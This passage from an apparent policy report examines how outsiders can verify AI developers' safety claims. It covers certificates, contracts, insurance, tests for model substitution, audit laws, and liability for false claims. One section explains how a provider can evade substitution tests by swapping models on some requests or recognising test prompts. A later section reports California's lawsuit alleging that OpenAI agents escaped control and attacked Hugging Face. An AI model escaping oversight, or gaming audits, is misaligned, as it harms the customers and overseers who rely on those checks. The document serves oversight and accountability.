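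In the November case, a reviewer might have found wording that revealed more of METR's evidence without explaining how Anthropic had sped up its research, such as a range in place of an exact figure. Or the reviewer might have agreed with every redaction. Readers would then have known that someone other than Anthropic thought the secrecy was justified.

Each additional person who reads confidential material adds a security risk, because they could leak it or be targeted by thieves. Six METR employees already have broad access inside Anthropic, so one reviewer who sees only the contested passages would probably add little risk. The risk would grow if each dispute had a different reviewer, which is a good reason to appoint a few permanent ones.

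Waiting two weeks for a reviewer to rule would have made little difference to METR's review of Anthropic's July models, which appeared about 16 weeks after the date it covered. The wait could matter a great deal for a test before release, because customers might already be using the model by the time the reviewer ruled. The evaluator should therefore be able to publish its overall conclusion at once. If it finds an immediate danger, it should also be free to tell the responsible government agency without waiting.

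Gafta awards are normally confidential, and an AI developer would probably want the same, but confidentiality can hide a pattern of losses from buyers. Suppose eight hospitals brought separate cases about the same filter and the developer lost seven. Each hospital would know only its own result, and a ninth could buy the assistant without learning of any of them. Publishing the awards without the developer's name wouldn't help much, because there are so few developers that readers could guess it, and buyers need the name anyway. A better compromise would be to publish the developer's name, the subject of each case and the outcome, while keeping the technical evidence confidential.

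A reviewer of AI redactions would have no standard comparable to the agreed laboratory methods and long-established contract terms that grain arbitrators rely on. The reviewer would have to decide whether "this would help our competitors" is a good enough reason to keep evidence of danger from the public. McCandlish's argument makes that especially difficult, because almost any detail about building better AI could help a rival go faster. One workable rule would let a developer withhold the method but not the size of the risk or the evaluator's confidence in that estimate.

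Disputes about whether a finding is correct would be even harder to resolve. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR's own team had some disagreements during its assessment, even though they had the same evidence. A panel could reliably rule on whether a partial answer meets a contract's definition of a refusal, but its members might also split over whether a model had crossed a threshold for dangerous acceleration. If they do, they should publish the vote and the minority's reasons with the decision.

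## What can a customer check before and after buying?

The hospital can read certificates, negotiate terms, buy insurance and test the service once its staff are using it, though it doesn't have the access that METR or Apollo gets. It can take a dispute to arbitration only if its contract allows that and somebody notices a problem.

### What three common certificates cover

Suppose the hospital asks about safety and the developer sends a SOC 2 report, an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and an AIUC-1 certificate. All three could be genuine even if the assistant fails on 5% of dangerous requests.

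**SOC 2** is an accounting firm's report on how a company protects the systems that handle its customers' data. The AICPA, the professional body for American accountants, sets the criteria. Every report covers security, and the company can choose to add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. For a Type 1 report, the accountants assess whether the company had suitable controls on a particular date. For a Type 2 report, they also test whether the controls worked over several months, and they list any failures.

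The hospital should ask for a Type 2 report and check which suppliers it excludes. If a small company built the assistant on another developer's model, the company's report may leave that developer out. The accountants who write the report might confirm that a manager approved every change to the assistant's filter, but they aren't required to test the assistant with dangerous requests.

**ISO/IEC 42001** is a 2023 international standard for how an organisation manages AI. It requires an AI policy, clear responsibilities, and a process for assessing risks and effects on people. A certification body checks these, issues a certificate that normally lasts three years, and checks again every year. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained one. The certificate covers how a company manages AI, not the answers its models give. In principle, a developer could assess the risk of its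 model helping someone make a pathogen, decide to accept a 5% failure rate, document that decision properly, and still be certified.

**AIUC-1** is closer to what the hospital needs because it tests behaviour. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that also sells insurance, wrote it for AI agents. The assessment firm Schellman says AIUC helps a company fix gaps, then tests the live system for problems such as invented facts, data leaks, unsafe use of tools and harmful outputs. The tests use thousands of adversarial scenarios, and AIUC repeats them every quarter. An assessor such as Schellman collects and audits the evidence and writes a report, and AIUC issues the certificate. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* offers a similar combination of testing and audit. According to Desai, the AICPA and AIUC now also offer a SOC 2 examination and AIUC-1 certification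 together.

AIUC has a conflict of interest because it wrote the standard, helps companies meet it, tests them, certifies them and can then sell them insurance. Desai, who runs Schellman, has warned against this kind of overlap, although AIUC is her company's partner. AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money by insuring an unsafe product.

| | Who issues it | What the examiner checks | What the hospital still needs to find out |
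|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2, Type 2 | An accounting firm | Whether controls over systems and data worked for several months | How the assistant answers dangerous requests |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | A certification body | Whether the company has a working process for managing AI risks | Whether the remaining risk is acceptable |
| AIUC-1 | AIUC | Policies, and the live system's behaviour under simulated attack | The refusal rate for the hospital's own list of toxins and pathogens |

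The hospital should ask for the full reports and check which product, version, settings and dates they cover, so that it doesn't mistake narrow findings for a broad endorsement.

### Certificates that prove little

In March 2026, an anonymous writer, deepdelver, accused Delve, a start-up that helps companies obtain certificates, of inventing evidence, writing auditors' conclusions for them and using audit firms that approved whatever they received (*Delve*, 2026). Inc. reports that Delve disputes the claims and attributes similarities between its clients' reports to standard templates. Several clients announced that they were moving to rivals. The allegations are unproven, but IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) points out that companies that relied on flawed certificates may be the ones facing liability.

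A genuine certificate can also mislead a buyer, as a proven fraud in medicine shows. The German certifier TÜV Rheinland approved the quality system of PIP, a French maker of breast implants. A hospital that saw only the certificate could easily have assumed that someone was checking the silicone. In 2010, French inspectors discovered that PIP was secretly filling many of the implants with cheap industrial silicone. The EU's highest court ruled in 2017 that a certifier in this position had no general duty to inspect the products, examine business records or make unannounced visits, although it had to act on evidence of a problem.

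The hospital can detect the most obvious fakes fairly easily by confirming that the accounting firm has a licence and looking up an accredited ISO certificate in IAF CertSearch, an international database. Neither check would reveal careless work by a qualified auditor.

### Terms to ask for

Certificates describe past work, while a contract can give the hospital rights if the assistant later gets worse. But developers' standard terms offer little protection. Anthropic's commercial terms from June 2025 provide its services "as is" and generally cap its liability at what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. OpenAI's business terms contain a similar cap. If the hospital pays $100,000 a year and a failure costs it $3 million, it could recover at most $100,000 under such a cap, even if it proved the developer was at fault.

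The hospital could ask for better terms. The ones below are invented, and the numbers are open to negotiation.

| Term | What the hospital might propose |
|---|---|
| Warranty | The installed assistant refuses at least 99% of requests in an agreed class, and partial answers count as failures |
| Audit right | An auditor acting for the hospital can inspect test records and settings once a year, and after any serious incident |
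| Permission to test | The hospital can send agreed dangerous requests without losing its account |
| Notice of changes | The developer gives 30 days' notice before changing the model, standing instructions, filters or routing |
| Notice of incidents | The developer reports a relevant failure within 72 hours, including one at another customer |
| Remedies | The hospital can leave without penalty, get a refund and recover losses up to $5 million |

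The warranty turns a sales claim into a promise that the hospital can enforce. The hospital needs permission to test because many developers' usage rules forbid dangerous requests, so an honest test could look like an attack. The requirement for advance notice of changes needs an exception for emergencies, because if attackers find a way past the filter, the hospital wants the developer to fix it that day and explain afterwards.

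Developers already give notice of some changes. For example, Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. That helps customers plan, but it doesn't cover changes to filters.

Government buyers have begun to require more. In April 2025 the White House budget office issued a memorandum, M-25-22, calling for contracts that let American agencies regularly monitor an AI system's performance and risks, and that require sellers to give notice before adding new AI features. A second memorandum, M-26-04, mainly concerns truthfulness and political neutrality. It told agencies to update their purchasing policies for large language models by March 2026. Sellers must provide at least an acceptable use policy, a document such as a model card, guidance for users and a way to report bad outputs. These minimum requirements rely on the seller's own documents, which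 a buyer would still have to verify.

European public buyers can use model contract clauses that a European Commission project updated in March 2025. The version for high-risk systems includes a right to audit. The clauses are voluntary, so a buyer still has to persuade the seller to accept them.

### Why small buyers rarely get these terms

A hospital that pays $100,000 a year has little bargaining power. If the developer agreed to a $5 million liability limit, it would be accepting a possible loss worth 50 years of the hospital's fees. Negotiating might also cost the developer more in legal fees than it would earn from the sale, so its easiest response is to offer the standard contract and refuse changes.

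Audit rights are also hard to grant to every customer. If 200 hospitals each sent an auditor for one week a year, the developer would need to host about four auditors at a time all year.

Hospitals could negotiate together through the group purchasing organisations that many American hospitals already use to buy supplies. Such a group could ask for one warranty, one shared audit and one list of required notices. If it represented 200 hospitals, it would bring $20 million a year in business, enough to justify a serious negotiation. A small buyer acting alone should probably give up the audit right first and insist on notice of changes and a right to leave. Those two terms cost the developer much less, and they let the hospital stop paying for a service it no longer trusts.

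### Insurers with money at stake

An insurer that must pay for a failure can demand tests before it offers cover, charge more for weak safeguards and refuse to insure the worst products. Rune Kvist, who runs AIUC, compared this to cheaper car insurance for drivers whose cars have airbags. He thinks systems that pass the AIUC-1 audit could get better terms, which would encourage developers to improve (Fortune, 2025).

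Some insurance for AI systems already exists. The German reinsurer Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025 the start-up Armilla began offering a policy through insurers at Lloyd's of London that can pay when a system performs worse than it did at its initial assessment. ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice agents, has announced insurance for them after an AIUC-1 certification that used more than 5,000 simulated attacks.

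Other insurers are instead moving to exclude AI-related claims. In 2025, W. R. Berkley drafted an exclusion for almost any claim connected with AI under several kinds of liability policy. Verisk, which writes standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies, effective January 2026. AIG and Great American also asked regulators to allow exclusions, though AIG said at the time that it had no plans to use them. The hospital should therefore check whether its existing policies cover the assistant.

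An insurer's incentive to check safety is also limited. If the policy pays at most $5 million, the insurer has no financial reason to care whether a disaster costs $10 million or $10 billion. A policy might cover wrong advice to a patient but exclude deliberate misuse by somebody trying to make a pathogen. AIUC's incentive to test strictly also depends on how much of each loss it bears itself rather than passing to other insurers.

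In theory, the hospital could compare insurance prices to judge which assistant is safer, but insurers don't yet have enough data to make that comparison reliable. Suppose an insurer covers 100 hospitals for a year and receives no claims. By the rule of three, the true claim rate could still be as high as 3% a year. If the average claim would cost $5 million, the fair annual price per hospital, before the insurer's expenses, could be anywhere from almost nothing to $150,000, which is more than the assistant costs.

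Two developers could get the same premium because the insurer can't tell them apart, or different premiums because one insurer made a more cautious guess. Past insurance claims also become less relevant every time a developer replaces its model. For now, the hospital can learn more by asking what tests the insurer required and which losses it refused to cover than by comparing premiums.

### Testing whether it is the same model

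After the hospital signs the contract, the developer could save money by running the assistant on a cheaper model, or on a quantised copy of the same model, which stores each weight with fewer digits. Asking the assistant what model it is doesn't help much, since the developer can instruct it to give any name.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, proposed a statistical check that needs only the text of a model's replies. It has four steps:

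1. **Reference.** The tester sends 25 prompts to a trusted copy of the model, about ten times each, and saves the 250 replies.
2. **Sample.** The tester sends the same prompts to the commercial service and saves another 250 replies.
3. **Comparison.** For each prompt, a program compares pairs of replies position by position and counts how often they contain the same token.
4. **Shuffling.** The program mixes the two sets of replies, splits them at random many times and checks how often a random split produces an equally large difference.

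For example, suppose two replies from the trusted copy match in 12 of 50 positions on average. Two replies from the service also match in 12, but a reply from the copy and one from the service match in only 8. The difference is then 12 + 12 − (2 × 8) = 8. It would be close to zero if the same model had written all the replies. If only three of 1,000 random splits give a difference of 8 or more, chance is a poor explanation for the result.

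In simulations, a test by Gao and colleagues had a median detection rate of 77.4% for changes such as quantisation and hidden watermarks, with a 5% false alarm rate. They then tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, and 11 gave significantly different replies from the weights Meta had published. Each check cost less than $1. The differences don't prove that the 11 companies cheated, because a company could have changed how the model chooses words or made a mistake in its software.

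### How a provider can avoid detection

The test is much less effective if the provider swaps models for only some requests. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) mixed replies from an original model with replies from a quantised copy. When 20% of the replies came from the copy, the test detected the change only about 5% of the time, no better than its false alarm rate.

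Other simple checks also failed. Cai and colleagues trained programs to distinguish an original model's writing from that of its quantised copy, but the programs were right only about half the time, no better than guessing. Ordinary benchmark scores barely differed either, with Llama 3 70B scoring 78.2% on a general knowledge test and its quantised version 77.8%. A provider could also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model. Cai and colleagues consider hardware attestation the most robust solution, but customers can use it only if the provider offers it.

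*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer method that is better at finding occasional substitutions. The method uses the claimed model to calculate how surprising each reply is, then adjusts for legitimate settings that make all the replies more or less predictable. It raises an alarm if too many replies still look very unusual.

With 200 requests, the method detected substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 test settings when 10% of replies were replaced. Two older methods, including the one from Gao and colleagues, never detected it in the comparable tests with short replies. The new method's false alarm rate was at most 6.9% for each of 26 ordinary, honest services. But it almost completely missed one substitute, an earlier release of the same model on its developer's own platform. When that model wrote replies of normal length, the method detected it at most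 7% of the time, even with 400 requests and a quarter of the replies replaced. Mei and colleagues work for a company, and other researchers should test the method on more models.

| Method | Requests | Main result | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | About 250 | 77.4% median detection of changes such as quantisation | About 5% detection when a quantised copy writes 20% of replies |
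| Mei and colleagues | 200 | At least 69% detection of 10% substitution in 13 of 16 settings | At most 7% detection for one older release |

Testers can compare an agent's tool choices as well as its text. *AgentProv* (2026) identifies models by the tools they choose in set situations, and it distinguished all 630 pairs of models in its experiments. The method could suit an assistant that looks up records or orders tests, though a provider that replaced the model only occasionally would be harder to catch.

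The hospital also has a good reason to buy access from the developer or an authorised cloud company. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined unofficial resellers that claim to offer well-known models, often at a discount. Of 24 endpoints (connections to particular models) tested at three resellers, 11 failed a check of the model's identity. On a set of medical exam questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.8% correctly through Google but only about 37% through the resellers. The three were popular resellers picked from 17 identified in the study, so the failure rate doesn't apply to resellers in general or to official services.

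### What if nobody else has the model?

The method from Mei and colleagues needs the claimed model's weights, which the hospital won't have if the developer keeps them secret. The older test needs only a set of trusted replies. The auditor could save 250 replies from the version it examines and give them to the hospital, which could send the same prompts through its own account after installation and compare the replies. The auditor would need to use the same standing instructions and settings as the hospital, or an honest developer could fail the test.

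The hospital should keep the prompts secret and send them from ordinary staff accounts over several days. If it sent all 250 prompts from one new account in a minute, the developer could easily recognise the test.

After that first check, the hospital could cheaply watch for later changes. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that repeatedly sends the letter "x" to a model, asks for a single token in reply, and records the probabilities the model gives to possible tokens. A lasting shift in these probabilities suggests that something has changed. At the prices used in the paper, hourly checks would cost about 14 cents a year, compared with $146 for the test from Gao and colleagues.

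Researchers monitored 189 endpoints from ten companies for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes at seven of the companies. Two of the companies replied to questions about earlier suspected changes but declined to give details. Their method for detecting changes can't distinguish a new model from new hardware or software. It also needs probabilities, which only 23% of the reachable endpoints provided on OpenRouter, a large marketplace for models.

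If the developer doesn't provide those probabilities, the hospital could use a later method that needs only the model's text output. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes how to find prompts to which a model is almost equally likely to give two different first tokens. Even a tiny change to the model can noticeably alter how often it gives each one. If the assistant answers one such prompt with "yes" about half the time in January and with "no" every time in February, something has probably changed. The method costs about a thirtieth as much as earlier text-only tests, but it can detect only changes made after monitoring starts. If the developer substituted a cheaper model before January, the hospital would be using the wrong model as its baseline.

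### When the model stays the same but the service changes

Identity tests are not enough, because a configuration change can invalidate an audit even when the model stays the same. Suppose the model alone refuses 97% of dangerous requests, and a filter blocks 80% of the harmful answers that remain. The assistant fails on 3% × 20% = 0.6% of dangerous requests, so the 99% claim is true. If the developer then loosens the filter to reduce complaints about blocked answers, and it blocks half of those harmful answers instead, the failure rate rises to 1.5% and the claim becomes false, even though the model's hash hasn't changed.

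Such changes have happened at large companies. In three incidents in 2025, users of the social network X received a version of xAI's chatbot Grok with altered standing instructions. xAI blamed two on rogue employees and one on a faulty update, according to Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues. Routing can also go wrong by accident. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues cite faults at Anthropic in 2025 that made Claude's answers worse and went undetected for weeks, even though they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak.

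*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) found that services offering the same named model differed greatly in stability, both between companies and within the same company.

Tests of a model's identity detect some of these changes but miss others. Mei and colleagues tested one service that openly adds its own standing instructions. Their method flagged it in 79% of tests with short replies and 99% of tests with longer ones, although they had no evidence that the service used a different model. A loosened filter is harder to notice. If the hospital's 25 test prompts are harmless, the filter blocks none of them before or after the change, so the replies look the same.

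The hospital therefore also needs to repeat some dangerous requests. In the filter example, it could send 2,000 requests that represent the agreed class and raise an alarm if more than 20 fail. If the requests are independent, this test would detect the loosened filter about 96% of the time and raise a false alarm about 1% of the time when the filter still works properly. Smaller hospitals could share the work if they all use the same settings, and a hospital could then check its own installation with far fewer requests.

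### A certificate with conditions and an expiry date

A certificate for the hospital's assistant would be more useful if it described the system the auditor tested and the changes that would make the result invalid. It could include:

- **The system:** the hash of the weights, the standing instructions, the filter settings, the connected tools and the rules for routing requests.
- **The result:** the number of requests and failures, the definition of a failure, and what the auditor couldn't examine.
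- **The conditions:** for example, the certificate lapses if the developer loosens a filter, connects a new tool or sends any requests to another model.
- **The expiry date:** the certificate ends after three months unless the auditor repeats the main tests.
- **The current status:** a web page where customers can see whether the auditor has suspended or withdrawn the certificate.

The developer may not want to publish its filter settings, because attackers could use them. It could instead publish a hash of the settings and let the auditor keep the details. Requiring a full new audit after every correction would discourage developers from fixing problems. A better rule would let the developer tighten a filter immediately, as long as it tells the auditor and the auditor runs a short set of tests within a week. The tests are needed because a stricter filter might block legitimate questions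 from doctors.

Data on how often services change can help an auditor choose the expiry date. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues found an average of 0.86 suspected changes per endpoint per year. If changes happened at random at that rate, an endpoint would have about an 81% chance of going three months without a change. The chance would fall to 42% over a year and 8% over three years, which is how long an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate normally lasts.

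These figures are only a rough guide. The researchers found no changes at OpenAI's 19 endpoints, while some other companies' endpoints changed more than twice as often as the average. They also couldn't tell which changes affected safety. A certificate for a management process might reasonably last three years, but a refusal rate measured on one version of a frequently updated assistant should expire much sooner.

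## What does the law require, and what follows a false claim?

The hospital gets a certificate with an expiry date only if the developer agrees to one. A law can require checks without the developer's consent and punish false statements. Three American states have passed comprehensive laws on frontier AI, but as of December 2026 none yet requires developers to undergo an outside audit.

### Who has to be checked?

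The three laws are California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. They share most of their definitions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). A frontier developer trains a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. The heaviest duties apply to large frontier developers, whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million.

The laws cover catastrophic risk. Illinois defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a weapon such as a pathogen, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. The hospital's worry about pathogens could fall under the law, but wrong dosage advice would not.

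| Law or code | Who it covers | Outside check | Standard | What the public sees | In force in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers | None required | The developer's own safety framework | The framework and a report on each new model | Yes, since 1 January 2026 |
| California SB 813 | Organisations that verify AI developers | None of developers | A state agency will convene groups to write it | Not settled | Enacted in 2026, with standards to follow |
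| California AB 1405 | Anyone who offers an AI audit | State registration of auditors | The registry's rules | A register of auditors | Enacted in 2026; California laws normally start the next 1 January |
| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developers | None required | The developer's own safety framework | The framework and a report on each new model | No, the main duties start on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers | A private auditor checks large ones every year | The Act's safety requirements, including the developer's own framework | A summary and a redacted audit report | No, the law starts on 1 January 2027 and audits in 2028 |
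| EU code of practice | Companies that sign it and offer the most capable general-purpose models | Outside evaluators assess each such model, with two exceptions | The code, and risk limits the developer sets | Summaries, where needed to manage the risk | Yes, but signing is voluntary |

SB 53 requires developers to describe how they use third parties, but a developer can comply by saying that outsiders did very little. The EU code goes further and calls for qualified, independent evaluators to test a model for each serious risk. A company can skip the independent testing if the model is at least as safe as one it has already assessed, or if it searched early and found nobody suitable. Companies could often use the second exception because so few evaluators are available. Meta refused to sign the code, but it still has to show that it meets the EU AI Act's underlying duties.

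According to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, California's two newer laws prepare for audits but don't require any developer to have one. Virginia has ordered a study of how to license auditors. Malackowski and Malackowski (2026) argue in their column *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* that the Illinois law relies on a profession that does not exist.

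### What an Illinois audit will show

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to hire an auditor with expertise in frontier AI safety each year. Neither side can have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the findings. The Act does not define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether Accenture could audit Anthropic.

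The auditor gets all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. The developer can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and take no copies. The auditor's signed report must say whether the developer substantially complied, describe material deviations, assess internal controls and explain the methods used. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

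This is mainly a compliance review. The developer's framework must cover ten subjects, including the security of model weights and the risks of models the developer uses only internally. But the developer chooses its own thresholds for dangerous abilities, so it can still write rules that are easy to meet.

Developers also decide what to redact. They can redact to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security, and must describe the character of each redaction and the reason for it. No neutral reviewer rules on disputes. Even the state attorney general is entitled only to a redacted report on request, although other provisions of the Act are written as if the state may sometimes hold an unredacted one.

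The Act protects safety employees who report a violation or a serious danger, whether to state or federal authorities or to people with authority inside the company. It does not cover reports to outside evaluators. The Act would protect an employee in Korbak's position who took a concern to the attorney general, but not one who took it to METR.

A developer that skips its audit faces a penalty of at most $1 million the first time and $3 million after that. The first penalty could cost less than an AAL-2 audit. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, $1 million is about 26 minutes of sales. The European Commission can fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover, or $600 million for the same company.

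### Why nobody can enforce the White House Accord

President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on 29 September 2026. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the text. Each company promises four layers of checks:

1. Internal controls monitor models during training and deployment for risks such as cyberattacks and biological threats.
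2. An internal team confirms that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended".
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure the company acts on them.

A developer can keep the third promise with a weak filter. If the filter is designed to stop only the most obvious requests for help with a pathogen, it can work exactly as intended and still miss most of the danger. The reports go to the board committee, and none of the four promises requires a company to publish them.

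The accord has no statute behind it, no penalty and no official with the power to inspect. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding", which is accurate in the sense that no court can order a company to keep its word. According to its text, it may later make sense to turn the promises into law.

A signatory could still get into legal trouble for what it says about the accord. If it told customers that an outside auditor had confirmed its controls when none had looked at them, it would be making a false statement of fact, which ordinary consumer law already forbids.

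### The federal bill

The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, would make outside checks compulsory across the United States. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced it in the House on 23 July 2026. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), large developers would have to publish information about their models, write plans for managing severe risks, report incidents and undergo review by independent verification organisations.

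Unlike under the Illinois law, the government would license the verifiers and could revoke their licences, and the verifiers would judge developers against the public standard of adequately mitigating catastrophic risk. A developer with a weak framework could therefore fail even if it followed that framework. OpenAI supports the required reviews, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

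The main dispute is over how the bill would affect state laws. The original version would have stopped states from adding new duties on audits, risk disclosure and incident reporting. On 19 November Trahan published a revised outline that would keep more protective state laws, but the full text had not appeared ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Someone would still have to decide whether Illinois's annual audit protects people more than a federal review that applies a stricter standard.

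Congress has not passed the bill, and the sponsors will have to reintroduce it if it doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won control of both houses of the new Congress and that several incoming committee chairs have promised to investigate technology companies. But none of the three speakers at a Washington panel on 1 December predicted a comprehensive law within a year (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

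### Five ways to punish a false claim

Suppose the developer's "99%" is false. The consequences depend on who heard the claim, what the developer knew and who is willing to sue.

**Frontier AI laws.** From January 2027, Illinois will forbid frontier developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. California already has a similar ban. Both exempt reasonable statements made in good faith. Illinois's ban covers every frontier developer, but its penalty clause mentions only large ones. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, so the hospital would have to rely on other laws.

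Under consumer protection law, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) treats a claim as deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable customer about something that matters to the purchase. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company intended to mislead. It also expects a company to have evidence for a factual claim before making it, so the developer could break the law by advertising "99%" without a proper test, even if the figure later turned out to be right.

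The FTC has applied this rule to an AI company. In 2025 it alleged that Workado had advertised a tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate, while independent testing on general text had found it 53% accurate. Workado agreed to an order that bars accuracy claims it can't support, but it did not have to pay a fine. The FTC generally can't impose civil penalties for a first deceptive claim of this kind.

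State penalties can be much larger because they apply to each violation. In 2022 a California appeal court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 per violation. If a court counts each copy of a brochure as a violation, a single false figure in it can lead to a very large penalty.

**Securities law.** Investors can sue a company that knowingly or recklessly misled them about something important, if they relied on the statement and lost money as a result. This applies to private companies that sell shares as well as listed ones. In 2025 American prosecutors charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app, with telling investors that AI completed purchases that workers were making by hand. The hospital can't sue on this basis unless it bought shares.

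A **contract claim** is the hospital's most direct route. If the 99% figure is a warranty, the hospital only has to show that the figure was false and caused a loss, even if the developer believed it. But standard terms may disclaim the warranty and cap damages at a year's fees. Many courts won't enforce such a cap in cases of deliberate fraud, but the hospital would then have to prove that the developer knew the figure was false.

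**Auditor liability.** The hospital might also have relied on a careless audit, but American courts have long limited negligence claims against auditors by people who aren't their clients. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), a lender lost money after relying on a company's certified accounts, and New York's highest court refused to hold the auditor liable for negligence. It feared that one mistake could make auditors liable to an unlimited number of strangers. In *Bily v. Arthur Young* (1992), California's highest court allowed only the client to sue an auditor for ordinary negligence, though people whom the auditor specifically meant to influence can sue over negligent misstatements.

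A hospital that wants to rely on an audit should therefore ask the auditor to name the hospital in writing as an intended user. Otherwise the only party with a clear right to sue may be the developer, which has little reason to complain about a report that was too favorable. Illinois law adds no remedy for the hospital. It requires the lead auditor to sign the report, but its penalties apply to developers.

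### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. The complaint relies on older, general laws against public nuisance and unfair competition. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) notes that no court has ruled on the allegations. The table draws on that article and Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

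| Subject | What California alleges | What OpenAI has said |
|---|---|---|
| The attack | OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards | Its agents did break into Hugging Face, and it has since strengthened safeguards |
| Public statements | OpenAI promised strict controls and constant oversight, but ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped | Its effort to understand and address the problem has been "extensive and transparent" |
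| Other incidents | There were at least 80, and OpenAI has admitted losing control of agents that many times | Every major AI lab has identified the same challenge, and the suit appears to single out OpenAI |
| The investigation | OpenAI answered subpoenas with public information and a few dozen redacted messages | It has engaged constructively with the attorney general |

California wants a court to order changes and make OpenAI give up profits from the alleged conduct. It also seeks $2,500 per violation, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). The total would depend on what the court counts as a violation. Counting each of the 80 incidents would bring the penalty to $200,000, but if a million people read a misleading promise, counting each reader would bring it to $2.5 billion.

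The deception claim will probably depend on how specific OpenAI's promises were. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes the company's leaders as saying that its first commitment is to build AI "in service of humanity". That statement would be very hard to prove false. A promise of constant oversight is easier to check, because a court can compare it with records of who was watching the agents and when.

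In another consumer case, Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in June over ChatGPT, alleging deceptive practices and fraudulent misrepresentation, among other claims. The state seeks up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). These allegations are also unproven.

An FTC official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers. Axios reported that the inquiry had started before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident. An inquiry does not mean that any of these companies broke the law.

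### Do penalties make claims truer or only vaguer?

A developer can avoid punishment for a false claim by telling the truth, but often also by saying nothing definite. In *Singh v. Cigna* (2019), investors sued a health insurer over its statements that it had policies and procedures for following government rules, after regulators found serious failures. A federal appeals court rejected their claim because the statements were too general for a reasonable investor to rely on. A developer that says "We take safety seriously" would probably be protected for the same reason.

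An invented example shows when penalties help. Suppose a precise claim of 99% would earn the developer $100,000 in extra profit, a vague claim would earn $60,000, and the penalty for a false precise claim is $1 million. A careful developer has a 5% chance of being wrong despite proper testing, and a careless one has a 50% chance.

If the state catches and punishes every false claim, the careful developer expects to lose $50,000 in penalties. It keeps only $50,000 from the precise claim, so it chooses the vague one, and buyers lose the figure that would have been most useful to them. If a good-faith exception excuses four out of five of the careful developer's honest mistakes, the expected penalty falls to $10,000 and the precise claim becomes the better choice. The careless developer can't use the exception and still prefers to be vague, so buyers can treat vagueness as a warning.

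This works only if somebody checks the claims. The careless developer gains $40,000 by being precise instead of vague, so the expected penalty must exceed that amount. If its claim has a 50% chance of being false, the state has to catch more than 8% of false claims. If the state catches only 5%, the careless developer publishes "99%" too, and buyers can't tell the two developers apart.

Evidence from other fields suggests that legal risk makes companies say less. In *Shareholder Litigation and Corporate Disclosure* (2018), Bourveau, Lou and Wang studied American states that made it harder for shareholders to sue directors on a company's behalf. After the change, companies in those states published more forecasts and longer discussions of their results. In Canada, a 2024 law required companies to have proper evidence for environmental claims, and the Pathways Alliance, a group of oil sands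 producers, responded by removing the content of its website. The removal doesn't show whether the deleted claims were false.

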